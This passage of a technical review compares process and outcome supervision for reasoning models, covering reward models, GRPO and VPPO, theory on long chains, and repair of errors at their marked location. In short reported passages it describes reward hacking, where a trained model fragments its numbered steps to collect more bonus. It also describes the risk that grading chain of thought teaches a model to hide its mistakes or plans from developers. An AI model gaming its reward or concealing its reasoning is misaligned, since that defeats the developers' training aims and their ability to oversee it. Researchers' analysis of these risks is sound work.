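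Step labels can have the same flaw if the person or model assigning them relies on the final answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares PRMs trained on labels from model verifiers. When the verifier was given the reference answer, it tended to accept flawed steps in solutions with right answers and reject sound steps in solutions with wrong ones. The resulting PRM scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, using a measure that combines performance on faulty and correct solutions. A PRM trained on labels from repeated votes on each step, made without the reference answer, scored 67.5. The difference is small, but PRM800K's labellers could also see the final answer.

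### Separating location from cleaner labels

Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment to remove these confounding factors. Human labels were too expensive for it, so they used their finished PRM, which they call the large PRM, to label training data for much smaller models, with about 200 times less pre-training compute. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

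| Label | Source of the verdict | Accepts lucky right answers? | Gives the location? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer outcome | Answer check | Yes | No |
| Large-PRM outcome | Large PRM | Only if it misses the flaw | No |
| Large-PRM process | Large PRM | Only if it misses the flaw | Yes |

For the process labels, the large PRM marked steps up to the first one it rated more than 20 per cent likely to be negative. Lightman and colleagues set the threshold this low because the large PRM slightly underestimated the chance that a step was negative. For the outcome labels, it marked a solution correct only if no step crossed the threshold. In the previous section's terms, the large PRM supplied both Ann's overall verdict and Ben's step marks on the same solutions, so the two always agreed on which solutions were wrong.

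The team then had each small reward model choose among 500 solutions per problem. Process labels did best at every training set size, and outcome labels from the large PRM beat final-answer labels. Both kinds of large-PRM label reject the same lucky solutions, so more accurate verdicts can't explain why process labels beat the large PRM's outcome labels. This is the paper's best evidence that marking an error's location itself helps a reward model learn. The gap between the two kinds of outcome label mostly measures the harm done by lucky solutions, but it also reflects mistakes the large PRM makes that an answer check would not, such as passing a solution whose answer is wrong.

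The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the effect of location. The ORMs use their prediction at the last token, while the PRMs combine scores from every step, so the scoring method changes along with the labels. The step labels also came from a model of similar design, whose judgments may be easier for small models to imitate than those of human labellers, who disagree and make mistakes. The experiment therefore shows the effect of marking where errors occur when a single, consistent model supplies the labels.

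Lightman and colleagues show these results only in a chart. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, read the gain from process supervision as about 8 percentage points over an outcome-supervised level of about 52 per cent. They do not specify which of the two outcome series they compared against, so the 8 points may include some benefit from cleaner verdicts. Lightman and colleagues consider the large-PRM outcome labels the more relevant baseline because MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of lucky answers, but they invite readers to draw their own conclusions.

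The choice of solutions also affects how much a reward model can learn from step labels. In a further test, a small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the team drew its training data from the highest-scoring ones. Four-fifths of those selected were convincing solutions with wrong answers. From the slope of the results, Lightman and colleagues estimate that this selection method made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. Retraining the selecting model along the way, as they had done when collecting PRM800K, was unstable and brought no further gain.

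### The earlier result on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of supervision in 2022. They had a 70-billion-parameter model write 96 solutions to each test problem in GSM8K. They weighted each solution using the reward model, chose the final answer with the greatest total weight, and output the highest-scoring solution that reached it. For each method, people also checked the reasoning for errors on 200 problems where the final answer was correct.

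| Method of selection | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The PRM's advantage in final answers is about nine problems out of 1,319. Its advantage in reasoning is within the range of disagreement between annotators. The ORM's error rate is 0.6 per cent and the PRM's is 0.5 per cent if two annotators must agree that a step is wrong, but the rates rise to 8.3 and 6.5 per cent if one is enough.

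Surprisingly, outcome labels alone removed most of the faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can compute the answer and compare it with the one given. If so, an ORM can solve much of the credit-assignment problem from outcomes alone. They caution that this may hold only in mathematics, where they expected wrong steps to rarely lead to right answers. Guo and colleagues later found competition solutions that did reach right answers through wrong steps, which suggests that it may not hold even in all of mathematics.

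The comparison was also a weak test of step labels. The PRM had only 1,560 human-labelled solutions, so Uesato and colleagues started it from the trained ORM, which meant it benefited from outcome labels too. They also tried deriving step labels automatically by matching intermediate numbers. This method left 15.9 per cent of final answers wrong, which is worse than the ORM, so labelling every step evidently did not help when the labels were poor.

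Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to the amount of supervision. In their small-scale chart, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly Uesato and colleagues' comparison. With more step labels, process supervision performs better. This explanation is plausible, but the two teams also used different models and problems, and the small-scale experiment varied the number of labels only on MATH. Uesato and colleagues' easier problems may be part of the explanation. Their solver got 41.1 per cent of these grade-school problems wrong when it gave a single answer. By the earlier arithmetic, at failure rates near a half, a step label carries only about two and a half times the information of an outcome label.

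### What comparisons from 2025 and 2026 find

These results come from a 2022 model and a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the score of 78.2 per cent on MATH does not indicate what current models can solve. More recent comparisons confirm the advantage of step labels in some settings but not in others.

Lee and colleagues trained four reward models under a common protocol: a discriminative ORM and PRM, which output only a score, and a generative ORM and PRM, which write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. In mathematics, with the human labels of PRM800K, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM overall, as Lightman and colleagues would predict. On multiple-choice questions from 14 domains, the two performed about equally. The generative PRM was not competitive there, and the generative ORM gave the most consistent gains.

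Outside mathematics, the step labels came from another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, because expert annotation in fields such as law and medicine is expensive. When Lee and colleagues added simulated noise to the step labels in mathematics, the discriminative PRM was particularly sensitive to it, while the generative ORM remained robust. The questions outside mathematics also had ten answer options each, so a random guess would sometimes be right, and the outcome labels probably counted some lucky solutions as correct. Errors in the step labels seem to have cancelled any benefit from avoiding lucky solutions.

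The solutions to the harder questions were also longer, and a PRM has to judge every step. If it wrongly rejects 2 per cent of sound steps, independently, it accepts a sound eight-step solution 85 per cent of the time, but a sound fifty-step solution only 36 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues show in theory and in their data that such errors compound with length. PRMs also tend to undervalue solutions that recover from an early mistake, because later steps don't change the verdict on that mistake. The generative PRM was further handicapped because its training kept a written check only if all its step verdicts matched the labels. This left about 94,000 examples, against 172,000 for the generative ORM, and severely changed the mix of solution lengths.

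Majority voting has also become harder to beat. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), reward models choose among 16 solutions to each problem, and the problems combine text and images. A standard PRM averages 54.96 per cent across four benchmarks, against 54.32 for majority voting, and does worse than voting on two of the four. Its average lead over voting, which needs no labels, is less than one point, whereas the PRM that Lightman and colleagues tested in 2023 led by almost nine. The 2026 paper's improved PRM reaches 56.50. The newer experiment can't show whether step labels beat outcome labels, because it has no ORM and far fewer solutions to choose from than the 1,860 that Lightman and colleagues used.

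## Whether training a reasoning model needs the error's location

Reinforcement learning makes the text of a reasoning model's high-scoring solutions more likely and the text of its low-scoring ones less likely. The score therefore affects the probability of individual lines, so an error's location might matter more in training than when a reward model only picks the best of many finished solutions, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged.

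### How one reward at the end reaches every step

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard method, as its baseline. In GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each solution's score and applies the result, called the advantage, to every token of that solution. Those tokens become more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, but the arithmetic here omits that step because it changes only the scale.

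Suppose the model writes four solutions to the ticket problem. Three are the familiar failure, and the fourth has the same first two lines but expands the bracket correctly and reaches 14. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct solution has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed one has −0.25. Within a failed solution, steps 1 and 2 get the same penalty as the faulty expansion in step 3. Across the whole group, however, the totals differ:

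| Line | From the correct solution | From the three failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Correct expansion | +0.75 | absent | +0.75 |
| Faulty expansion | absent | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Comparing solutions lets training discourage the faulty expansion and leave the correct opening alone, even though nobody labeled the step containing the error.

It can't always do so. If all four solutions fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the one success took the other route, pricing all 30 tickets at the child rate, then steps 1 and 2 appear only in failures and receive a total of −0.75, although they are correct. More samples make both cases rarer. Two recent theory papers seem to disagree on how many samples are needed and how fast that number grows with the length of the solution.

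### What the theory papers assume about long chains

The optimistic result comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They treat a solution as a sequence of H steps, each with its own hidden reward, and assume that the outcome label is the sum of those rewards. The learner has a fixed dataset of n solutions with their totals. From a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, it chooses the function whose step rewards add up most closely to the totals. Now take any new model whose quality one wants to predict. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen function's estimate of that model's average total reward is wrong by at most a constant times

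H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

where N is the number of candidate functions and C measures coverage, explained below. If C stays fixed, a given accuracy needs a number of solutions proportional to H³, so doubling the length of the chain multiplies the requirement by up to eight. That is a real cost, but a polynomial one, and on this basis Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. They suspect that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms.

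The proof of the theorem relies on many solutions passing through the same intermediate state. In a single solution, a reward function could overrate one step, underrate another by the same amount, and still match the total. But if solutions reach the equation 12a + 8(30 − a) = 296 by various openings and leave it by various continuations, an error in the value of an opening cannot cancel against all the continuations at once.

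The problem is coverage, measured by C. This is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, between how often the new model reaches a state and takes a given step there and how often the model that produced the data did. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options at each, and the old model chose at random while the new one always takes the first option. If the state records only the position in the chain, the ratio is 2 at every step. For whole solutions, it is 2²⁰, or about a million. The theorem's main achievement is that it needs only the smaller ratio. But a language model's state is normally all the text so far, so the last state contains almost the whole solution. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge, when discussing a related training method applied token by token, that the small ratio then essentially becomes the large one.

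The pessimistic result is Emadi's. *The Critical Horizon* distinguishes outcome supervision and process supervision from an intermediate regime, k-step supervision, in which the learner sees the outcome plus marks at steps k, 2k, 3k and so on. The main theorem concerns two hypotheses about a step t: that it was valid, or that it contained an error. Δ² measures how differently the two hypotheses distribute the state of the solution just after that step. Every later step blurs the difference, and the theorem assumes that at most a fraction η, smaller than 1, survives each time. When little of the difference remains at the end, telling the hypotheses apart from outcomes, with a combined error rate of ε, requires at least

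n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

outcomes. With Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, a million outcomes can at best judge steps up to about 110 places before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32. Doubling the data at η = 0.9 buys fewer than seven more steps.

How severe this is depends on η, and Emadi's method of bounding η allows a rough estimate for reasoning. If each step of a sound solution is right with probability p and no later step repairs an error, then η is at most p. Steps that are 90 per cent reliable give the limit of 110, and steps that are 99 per cent reliable raise it above 1,100. Early steps are hard to judge mainly because, in a long and unreliable chain, a solution that was sound at step t usually fails later anyway, so it ends the same way as one that was already broken.

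Occasional checks help a lot. At η = 0.7, a 100-step chain needs at least three evenly spaced checks, which leaves no step more than 25 places from the next verdict. But each check has to cover the whole prefix. Checking only whether step 50 follows from step 49 could miss an error at step 40, just as step 4 of the ticket solution follows from step 3.

The two theorems do not contradict each other. Emadi states that deep chains do not meet the conditions of the optimistic result, because their coverage worsens exponentially with length. The theorems also differ in what counts as success. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie add up rewards, so a solution with nine good steps out of ten is worth 0.9 of a perfect one, whereas a chain in which every step must be valid is worth nothing after one error.

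*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that the second difference matters even when coverage is good. When rewards add up, replacing step rewards with one total increases the data needed by a factor of H, and no algorithm can avoid this. When every step must succeed, any learner working from a fixed dataset may need on the order of 2^H solutions. For example, a combination lock might have 20 dials with two positions each, and a learner might have a record of random attempts and whether each one opened the lock. Every position of every dial appears in about half the attempts, so coverage is excellent, but only about one attempt in a million succeeds, and every failure is recorded the same way. If the record also showed which dials were right, a handful of attempts would be enough to find the combination.

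Such a gap can arise even in short problems. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes all three people who wrote the optimistic paper, studies a learner that gathers its own data. It constructs a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes a number of attempts exponential in d, the number of parameters in the reward function. With step rewards, known algorithms need a number roughly proportional to d². The paper also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when a form of coverage holds. The team's position is therefore best read as a set of conditions rather than a single answer to the question in the optimistic paper's title.

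Mathematical reasoning is closer to the lock than to the sum, though some errors do no harm, as in the face-mask solution. But the lower bounds describe worst cases, and a trained language model does not start by guessing at random. If a quarter of its attempts already succeed, as in the group of four, outcomes provide plenty of information. In theory, knowing an error's location should help most on problems the model almost never solves.

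### Inferring the location from outcomes

If comparing solutions can separate good steps from bad, a reward model might learn to locate errors from final answers alone. Jia, Fang and colleagues (a different Jia) propose a method for this in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. It is based on the prefix labels described earlier, which change from 0 to 1 at the first error and stay there, but the model is not given these labels. Instead, it predicts the probability p that each prefix contains an error. A formula pools these predictions into one number for the whole solution, and training compares that number with a label for whether the final answer is correct.

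Training is sensitive to the choice of formula. The obvious formula takes the highest prediction across prefixes, since a solution is wrong if any prefix is wrong. When the team tried this, the model quickly degenerated into an ordinary ORM. It made a meaningful prediction at the last prefix and trivial ones elsewhere, because the last prefix is the whole solution and judging it is enough to fit the outcome.

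Their replacement is a weighted average in which prefixes with higher predictions get more weight:

pooled prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ e^(pⱼ/α)

A small α makes this behave like the maximum, and a large α makes it behave like a plain average. Consider the ticket solution, which should pool to 1 because its answer is wrong, under two sets of predictions:

| Predictions for the five prefixes | Pooled, α = 0.5 | Pooled, α = 0.1 |
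|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (true labels) | 0.92 | above 0.999 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (last prefix only) | 0.65 | above 0.999 |

Training favours the true labels at α = 0.5 but barely distinguishes them from the ORM's shortcut at α = 0.1. Yet Jia, Fang and colleagues' main theorem, that the true labels are the unique best fit, requires α to be small. They acknowledge a tension between theory and practice in choosing α.

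A third set of predictions, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, also pools to 1 for any α, so the failed solution alone gives no reason to call steps 1 and 2 sound. That reason has to come from correct solutions that begin the same way, since their prefixes should all be 0. GRPO makes the same comparison within a group, and the theorem includes it as an assumption that no set of sound prefixes appears in wrong solutions more than M times as often as in right ones, for some fixed M. The assumption fails if a hard problem has a sound opening that the model never completes correctly, and that opening then looks as bad as an error.

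The theorem also assumes that each solution is labeled by whether it contains an error. The training labels instead record whether the final answer is right, so solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning mislead this model as they do an ORM. The team trained on solutions from Math-Shepherd, a public dataset, after discarding its automatically generated step labels. They report that their models beat other outcome-supervised PRMs both at identifying errors and at choosing among solutions. Those PRMs also learned without human step labels, so the comparison does not show that inferred error locations are as good as human-marked ones.

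### Rewarding the steps before the first error

Liu and colleagues do the opposite and give the model being trained the error's location directly. Their method, verifiable prefix policy optimisation (VPPO), treats correct solutions as GRPO does. For a failed solution, an existing PRM scores each step, and the first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first error. They chose this threshold by testing the PRM on ProcessBench. Tokens in the steps before the error receive a reward of 0.5, and the rest receive 0. The method averages these rewards over each solution's length, averages again over the group, and subtracts the result from the rewards.

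For the ticket solution, assume that all five steps are equally long and that the whole sound prefix earns the bonus. The advantages, again without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, are then:

| Correct solutions in a group of four | Method | Correct solution | Steps 1–2 of a failure | Steps 3–5 of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GRPO | none | 0 | 0 |
| None | VPPO | none | +0.3 | −0.2 |
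| One | GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| One | VPPO | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Three | GRPO | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Three | VPPO | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

The largest qualitative difference is in the first pair of rows, where every attempt fails. GRPO then provides no training signal, while VPPO still encourages the sound opening steps and discourages those that follow. In an idealised tree of reasoning steps where correct paths are rare, Liu and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows roughly as 2^H/H with outcome rewards and roughly in proportion to H with their rewards. The last row shows that when most of the group succeeds, VPPO still gives the sound opening of a failed solution a negative advantage, though a smaller one. A variant raises these negative values to zero, and the team found that it worked better for models already tuned to follow instructions.

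Failed solutions often contain correct work worth keeping. In 3,000 failed attempts collected during training, 88 per cent had at least one correct step before the first error, and these steps made up 34 per cent of the solution on average. The team also kept the correct openings of failed attempts at 30 questions from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and had the model continue from them. On eight questions where all 32 original attempts had failed, at least one continuation reached the right answer. This suggests that the openings help, but the model continued each one 32 times, so a question could receive up to 1,024 new attempts, compared with the original 32. Some of the eight successes may be due more to the extra attempts than to the openings.

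In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three open models from Alibaba's Qwen family to compare VPPO with GRPO and with two other methods that use step scores. The first, labelled "Mixed" below, combines the average PRM score of all steps with the outcome. The second, "RTS", gives a failed solution partial credit according to the share of its steps that come before the first error. Both assign a single number to the whole solution. The results are percentages of correct answers averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per question.

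| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Mixed | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| RTS | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

VPPO has the best average score on every model, 1.4 to 1.9 points above GRPO's. It has the highest score in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, so the paper's description of it as outperforming all baselines is true of the averages but not of every benchmark. On the 8-billion-parameter model, about two-thirds of its gain over GRPO comes from one competition, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, where the score rose from 5.4 to 12.9. VPPO also usually raised the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. With 128 attempts at AIME problems, it beat GRPO by 2.5 to 6.6 points.

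The comparison between VPPO and RTS is the most direct evidence on whether the error's location is useful. RTS also uses the position of the first error, but it turns that position into a single number and rewards or penalises steps 1, 2 and 3 of the ticket solution equally. It did worse than GRPO on both base models and barely better on the third model. Knowing where the error is seems to help when the reward changes at that point in the text. VPPO also differs from RTS in other ways, including how it normalises rewards, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment that changed only the placement of the reward would provide.

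### Rewarding the share of correct steps

A smaller experiment tested a reward that counts good steps regardless of where they occur. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B (about half a billion parameters) on GSM8K with GRPO. Their process reward was the proportion of steps whose calculations matched those in the reference solution, minus a penalty if the chain was more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tried the outcome reward alone and three mixtures of the two. They then examined the reasoning on 45 questions, using GPT-4o to classify the errors.

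| Reward | Correct answers, 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

Process-only training gave the most correct answers but the least coherent reasoning. The model wrote long chains that repeated steps, drifted from the problem and contradicted themselves, which Palandye and colleagues describe as "locally plausible but globally inconsistent reasoning". Their abstract states that process-only training produced more valid steps and chain lengths closer to the reference, but their results table shows the opposite. Process-only training scored lower than outcome-only training on valid reasoning and on the share of matching steps (0.64 against 0.77), and its chain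 lengths differed more from the reference (by 6.49 steps against 3.64).

Each condition had only one training run, and on 45 questions the difference between 22 and 40 per cent is ten valid chains against eighteen. The ten-point lead in accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because the reward drew on the numbers in a worked solution. These normally include the final answer, so "process only" contained a lot of outcome information. The reward was one proportion for the whole chain and did not identify which step had failed, so the experiment tests the effect of a richer score rather than the value of an error's location.

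The incoherence fits a problem that Emadi analyses separately. Adding up marks for each step rewards solutions that are mostly right, but a proof or calculation usually has to be right throughout. Among 50 model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, Emadi found that 16 per cent had at least four-fifths of their steps correct and still reached a wrong answer. Rewarding only chains that are right throughout, however, can weaken the training signal. If each of 100 steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the signal for improving a step is about 0.6 per cent of what the additive reward provides. Emadi suggests starting with the additive reward and moving towards the stricter one as the model improves.

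### Objections to training on steps

In its 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek gives three practical objections to process reward models. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and using a model as the judge leads to reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

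Liu and colleagues ran into the first and last of these together. They had told the model to number its steps, and a program split the text at each "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. When they rewarded the whole sound prefix, the model began cutting its reasoning into ever smaller pieces. A large step that contained an error became several small correct steps followed by a small wrong one, so more text earned the bonus. To prevent this, they withheld the bonus from the end of the prefix, over a stretch as long as the problem statement. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved results, but it also withholds the bonus from correct steps. The ticket problem is about as long as steps 1 and 2 together, so the ticket solution would earn little or no bonus. The team acknowledge that the method still depends on the numbering format and that the best length to cut may vary.

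The VPPO paper responds to the difficulty of judging steps by using the PRM only to locate the first error. It accepts that step scores are noisy and have no clear correct value, whereas the position of the first error has a clear answer that benchmarks can check. VPPO also runs the PRM only on solutions whose final answer is wrong, so a PRM mistake cannot penalise a correct solution. For the same reason, the method never catches flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Running the PRM made each training step take only about 1.1 times as long as in GRPO. This is a reasonable defence for mathematics problems with checkable answers, but it doesn't answer DeepSeek's objection for general reasoning, where the steps may have no natural boundaries and the PRM may be much less reliable.

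*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's practice of keeping automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The practice reflects a different concern, that rewarding the text changes what developers can learn from it. If a grader marks down the faulty expansion in step 3, the model may learn to expand brackets correctly, or it may learn to leave out the expansion and go straight from step 2 to an answer. Fewer errors appear in the text in both cases, but in the second the model still makes the mistake. Similarly, if the reasoning contains a plan that developers would want to know about, penalising the text might remove the plan or only the evidence of it.

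This runs against Uesato and colleagues' argument that process supervision makes reasoning easier to understand, because readable text is a poor guide if it no longer reflects how the model reached its answer. Liu and colleagues answer the worry about noisy scores and part of the worry about hacking, but their benchmarks measure final answers, so a model that had learned to leave its mistakes out of its written reasoning could do just as well on them.

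## Using the location to repair a solution

An error's location can also help repair a single failed solution, without training a model on it. A person or model keeps the steps before the marked one and rewrites the solution from that step onward. When a language model does the repair, the new ending is a rollout from the shortened prefix.

### Where the mark has to fall

If a checker marks step 3 of the ticket solution, the model keeps steps 1 and 2, and a correct expansion leads to 14. If the checker marks step 5, the model keeps the equation 11a = 56, and any valid step from there gives 5.09 again. The model can reach a whole number only by rounding or contradicting what it has kept.

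A mark that falls too early does less harm than one that falls too late. With a mark at step 2, the model discards the faulty expansion but also has to set up the equation again, which gives it one more chance to make an error. Suppose the model gets each new step right 90 per cent of the time. Repair then succeeds about 73 per cent of the time from a mark at step 3 (0.9³), 59 per cent from a mark at step 1 (0.9⁵), and never from a mark at step 4 or 5.

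Marking the error at step 1 amounts to starting again, which doesn't require knowing where the error is. In this short solution, knowing the location therefore raises the chance of success only from 59 to 73 per cent. If twenty correct steps came before the same last three, it would raise the chance from 9 to 73 per cent, so the location matters far more in long solutions.

### Repair with the right location supplied

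*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* tested this procedure in 2023. PaLM 2 Unicorn, a Google model, wrote 2,186 solutions to five kinds of puzzle, which the team released as the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset. The puzzles were sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and "Dyck languages", which asks for the brackets that close a sequence. The first four have 300 solutions each, 255 with wrong answers and 45 with right ones. The bracket task has 986, and a program labelled most of them.

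On the four tasks with human labels, annotators agreed almost perfectly about the first wrong step. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. The conditions favoured agreement, because the annotators could see the correct answer and the team had picked tasks whose mistakes would be unambiguous.

At least 17 arithmetic solutions have a wrong answer but no marked mistake. This may be partly because the team deleted an incorrect first step from every solution before annotation. The solutions had copied that step from the worked examples in the arithmetic prompt.

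The team then asked five models to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.87 per cent overall, and PaLM 2 never passed 25 per cent, though these scores are now out of date. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step instead of just answering yes or no, its score rose from 65 to 91 per cent on tracking objects but fell from 68 to 10 per cent on logical deduction. The team suspects that every extra piece of output gives a model another chance to report an error that isn't there.

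For the repair test, PaLM 2 received the annotated location of the error in its own solution. It had up to eight tries to replace the marked step with a different one. It then finished the solution from there. As a control, the team repeated the procedure from randomly chosen locations.

| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers broken: true location | Right answers broken: random location |
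|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Models corrected between 7 and 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers when given the true error location than when given a random one. The random control did better than one might expect because a random mark can easily land on the right step in a short solution, and a mark placed before the error still has only correct steps before it. The paper's title slightly overstates the models' ability to correct errors, since between 56 and 82 per cent of the wrong answers stayed wrong after one attempt even with a perfect location.

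### When repair does more harm than good

Repair can make a right answer wrong, because a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step, as the face-mask solution did. In logical deduction, 294 of the 300 solutions contain a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers come from flawed reasoning. Regenerating from the mistake may improve the reasoning but lead to a wrong answer.

Let p be the share of answers that are right before repair, g the share of wrong answers that repair fixes, and l the share of right answers that it breaks. Afterwards the share of right answers is

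p(1 − l) + (1 − p)g

which is higher than p only if

p < g / (g + l)

For tracking objects, with g = 0.439 and l = 0.067, the limit is about 87 per cent. A model that starts at 50 per cent would improve to 68.6, while one that starts at 99 would fall to 92.8. For word sorting, the limit is only 68 per cent. These limits are rough because they are based on very few losses (five of the 45 right answers in word sorting). If a program can check the answer, repair no longer risks spoiling correct solutions, because they can be left alone.

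The team also simulated error-finders of varying accuracy, which gave the true location some of the time and a wrong one otherwise. For most tasks, the gains on wrong answers exceeded the losses on right ones once accuracy reached about 60 to 70 per cent. By the formula, a model that is right half the time breaks even when g = l, while a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would need g to be nine times l. The threshold also isn't sharp, because on three of the five tasks the gains exceeded the losses even with random locations. GPT-4's accuracy of 52.87 per cent was below 60 per cent, as was that of a small classifier that the team trained on four tasks at a time and tested on the fifth, which scored from 6 to 38 per cent.

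### Models that locate their own errors

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that models can locate their own errors if they write their reasoning in discrete pieces. In their method, Thought-ICS, the model writes one thought at a time (an observation, a calculation or a deduction) and marks where it ends. When an answer check reports a failure, the model rereads its numbered thoughts, identifies the first wrong one, and continues from the thought before it. In the comparison condition, the model writes continuous reasoning and has to quote the faulty passage. The team tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense.

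One of their examples shows how marking the error too late can make a repair fail. A third of the particles moving with a Lorentz factor of 20 survive long enough to reach a detector, and the question is what Lorentz factor would let two-thirds survive. The model set up the wrong inequality in step 6 and concluded in step 10 that the answer was about 40. It first marked step 10 as the error, kept steps 1 to 9, and reached the same wrong answer. It then marked step 6, went back to step 5, used the law of exponential decay, and got the correct value of about 54.

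Across the experiments, when the model marked an error in a solution divided into discrete thoughts, the prefix before the mark was error-free 60 to 80 per cent of the time, against about 42 per cent for continuous text. Repairs from an error-free prefix were two to four times as likely to succeed as repairs from a prefix containing an error, but the difference was only 5.1 percentage points. Together, these two figures imply that a single repair from an error-free prefix succeeded roughly 7 to 10 per cent of the time. Some of the difference may arise because a model is likely to be better at both locating and repairing errors on easier problems.

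Samanta and colleagues report that the method raises accuracy by 20 to 40 points when an answer check triggers each repair. Much of this comes from writing in discrete thoughts, before any repair takes place. The results on AIME problems show how much:

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Discrete thoughts, before repair | Discrete thoughts, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21% | 61% | 72% |
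| Qwen2.5-32B | 18% | 53% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39% | 41% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 65% | 70% |

For the largest model, repair accounts for 5 of the 46 points. Another problem is that the repeated check lets a model reach the right answer to multiple-choice questions by guessing. Random guessing among four options, with a check after each guess, would succeed within eight tries 90 per cent of the time. Thought-ICS averaged 8.5 iterations on problems that needed more than one correction, so some of its gains on multiple-choice questions are probably luck.

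The comparison between discrete and continuous reasoning also favours discrete reasoning. A model that misquoted its own text by a few characters had to start from scratch, and only a third of the continuous cases gave usable positions for judging its accuracy. The reference locations came from three other models, which all agreed on 51 per cent of the discrete solutions. When they disagreed, the team used the earliest step any of them named.

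The newer results do not show that discrete thoughts overcame the weakness found in the 2023 experiment, because PaLM 2 had also written its solutions one numbered step at a time. Better models and a more forgiving measure could explain much of the apparent progress. The newer study counts any mark at or before the first error as clean, while the older one required the exact step.

The models did worse without an answer check. When a model judged its own answers, it made 10.9 per cent of the right ones wrong and corrected 6.2 per cent of the wrong ones. By the earlier formula, repair at those rates lowers the accuracy of any model that is right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Samanta and colleagues reduced the damage by restoring the original answer whenever the model judged its solution wrong but could not find the error, or ran out of attempts. With that rule, the larger models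 improved on average, but the smallest ones often still did best with ordinary reasoning.

### Finding an error by correcting it first

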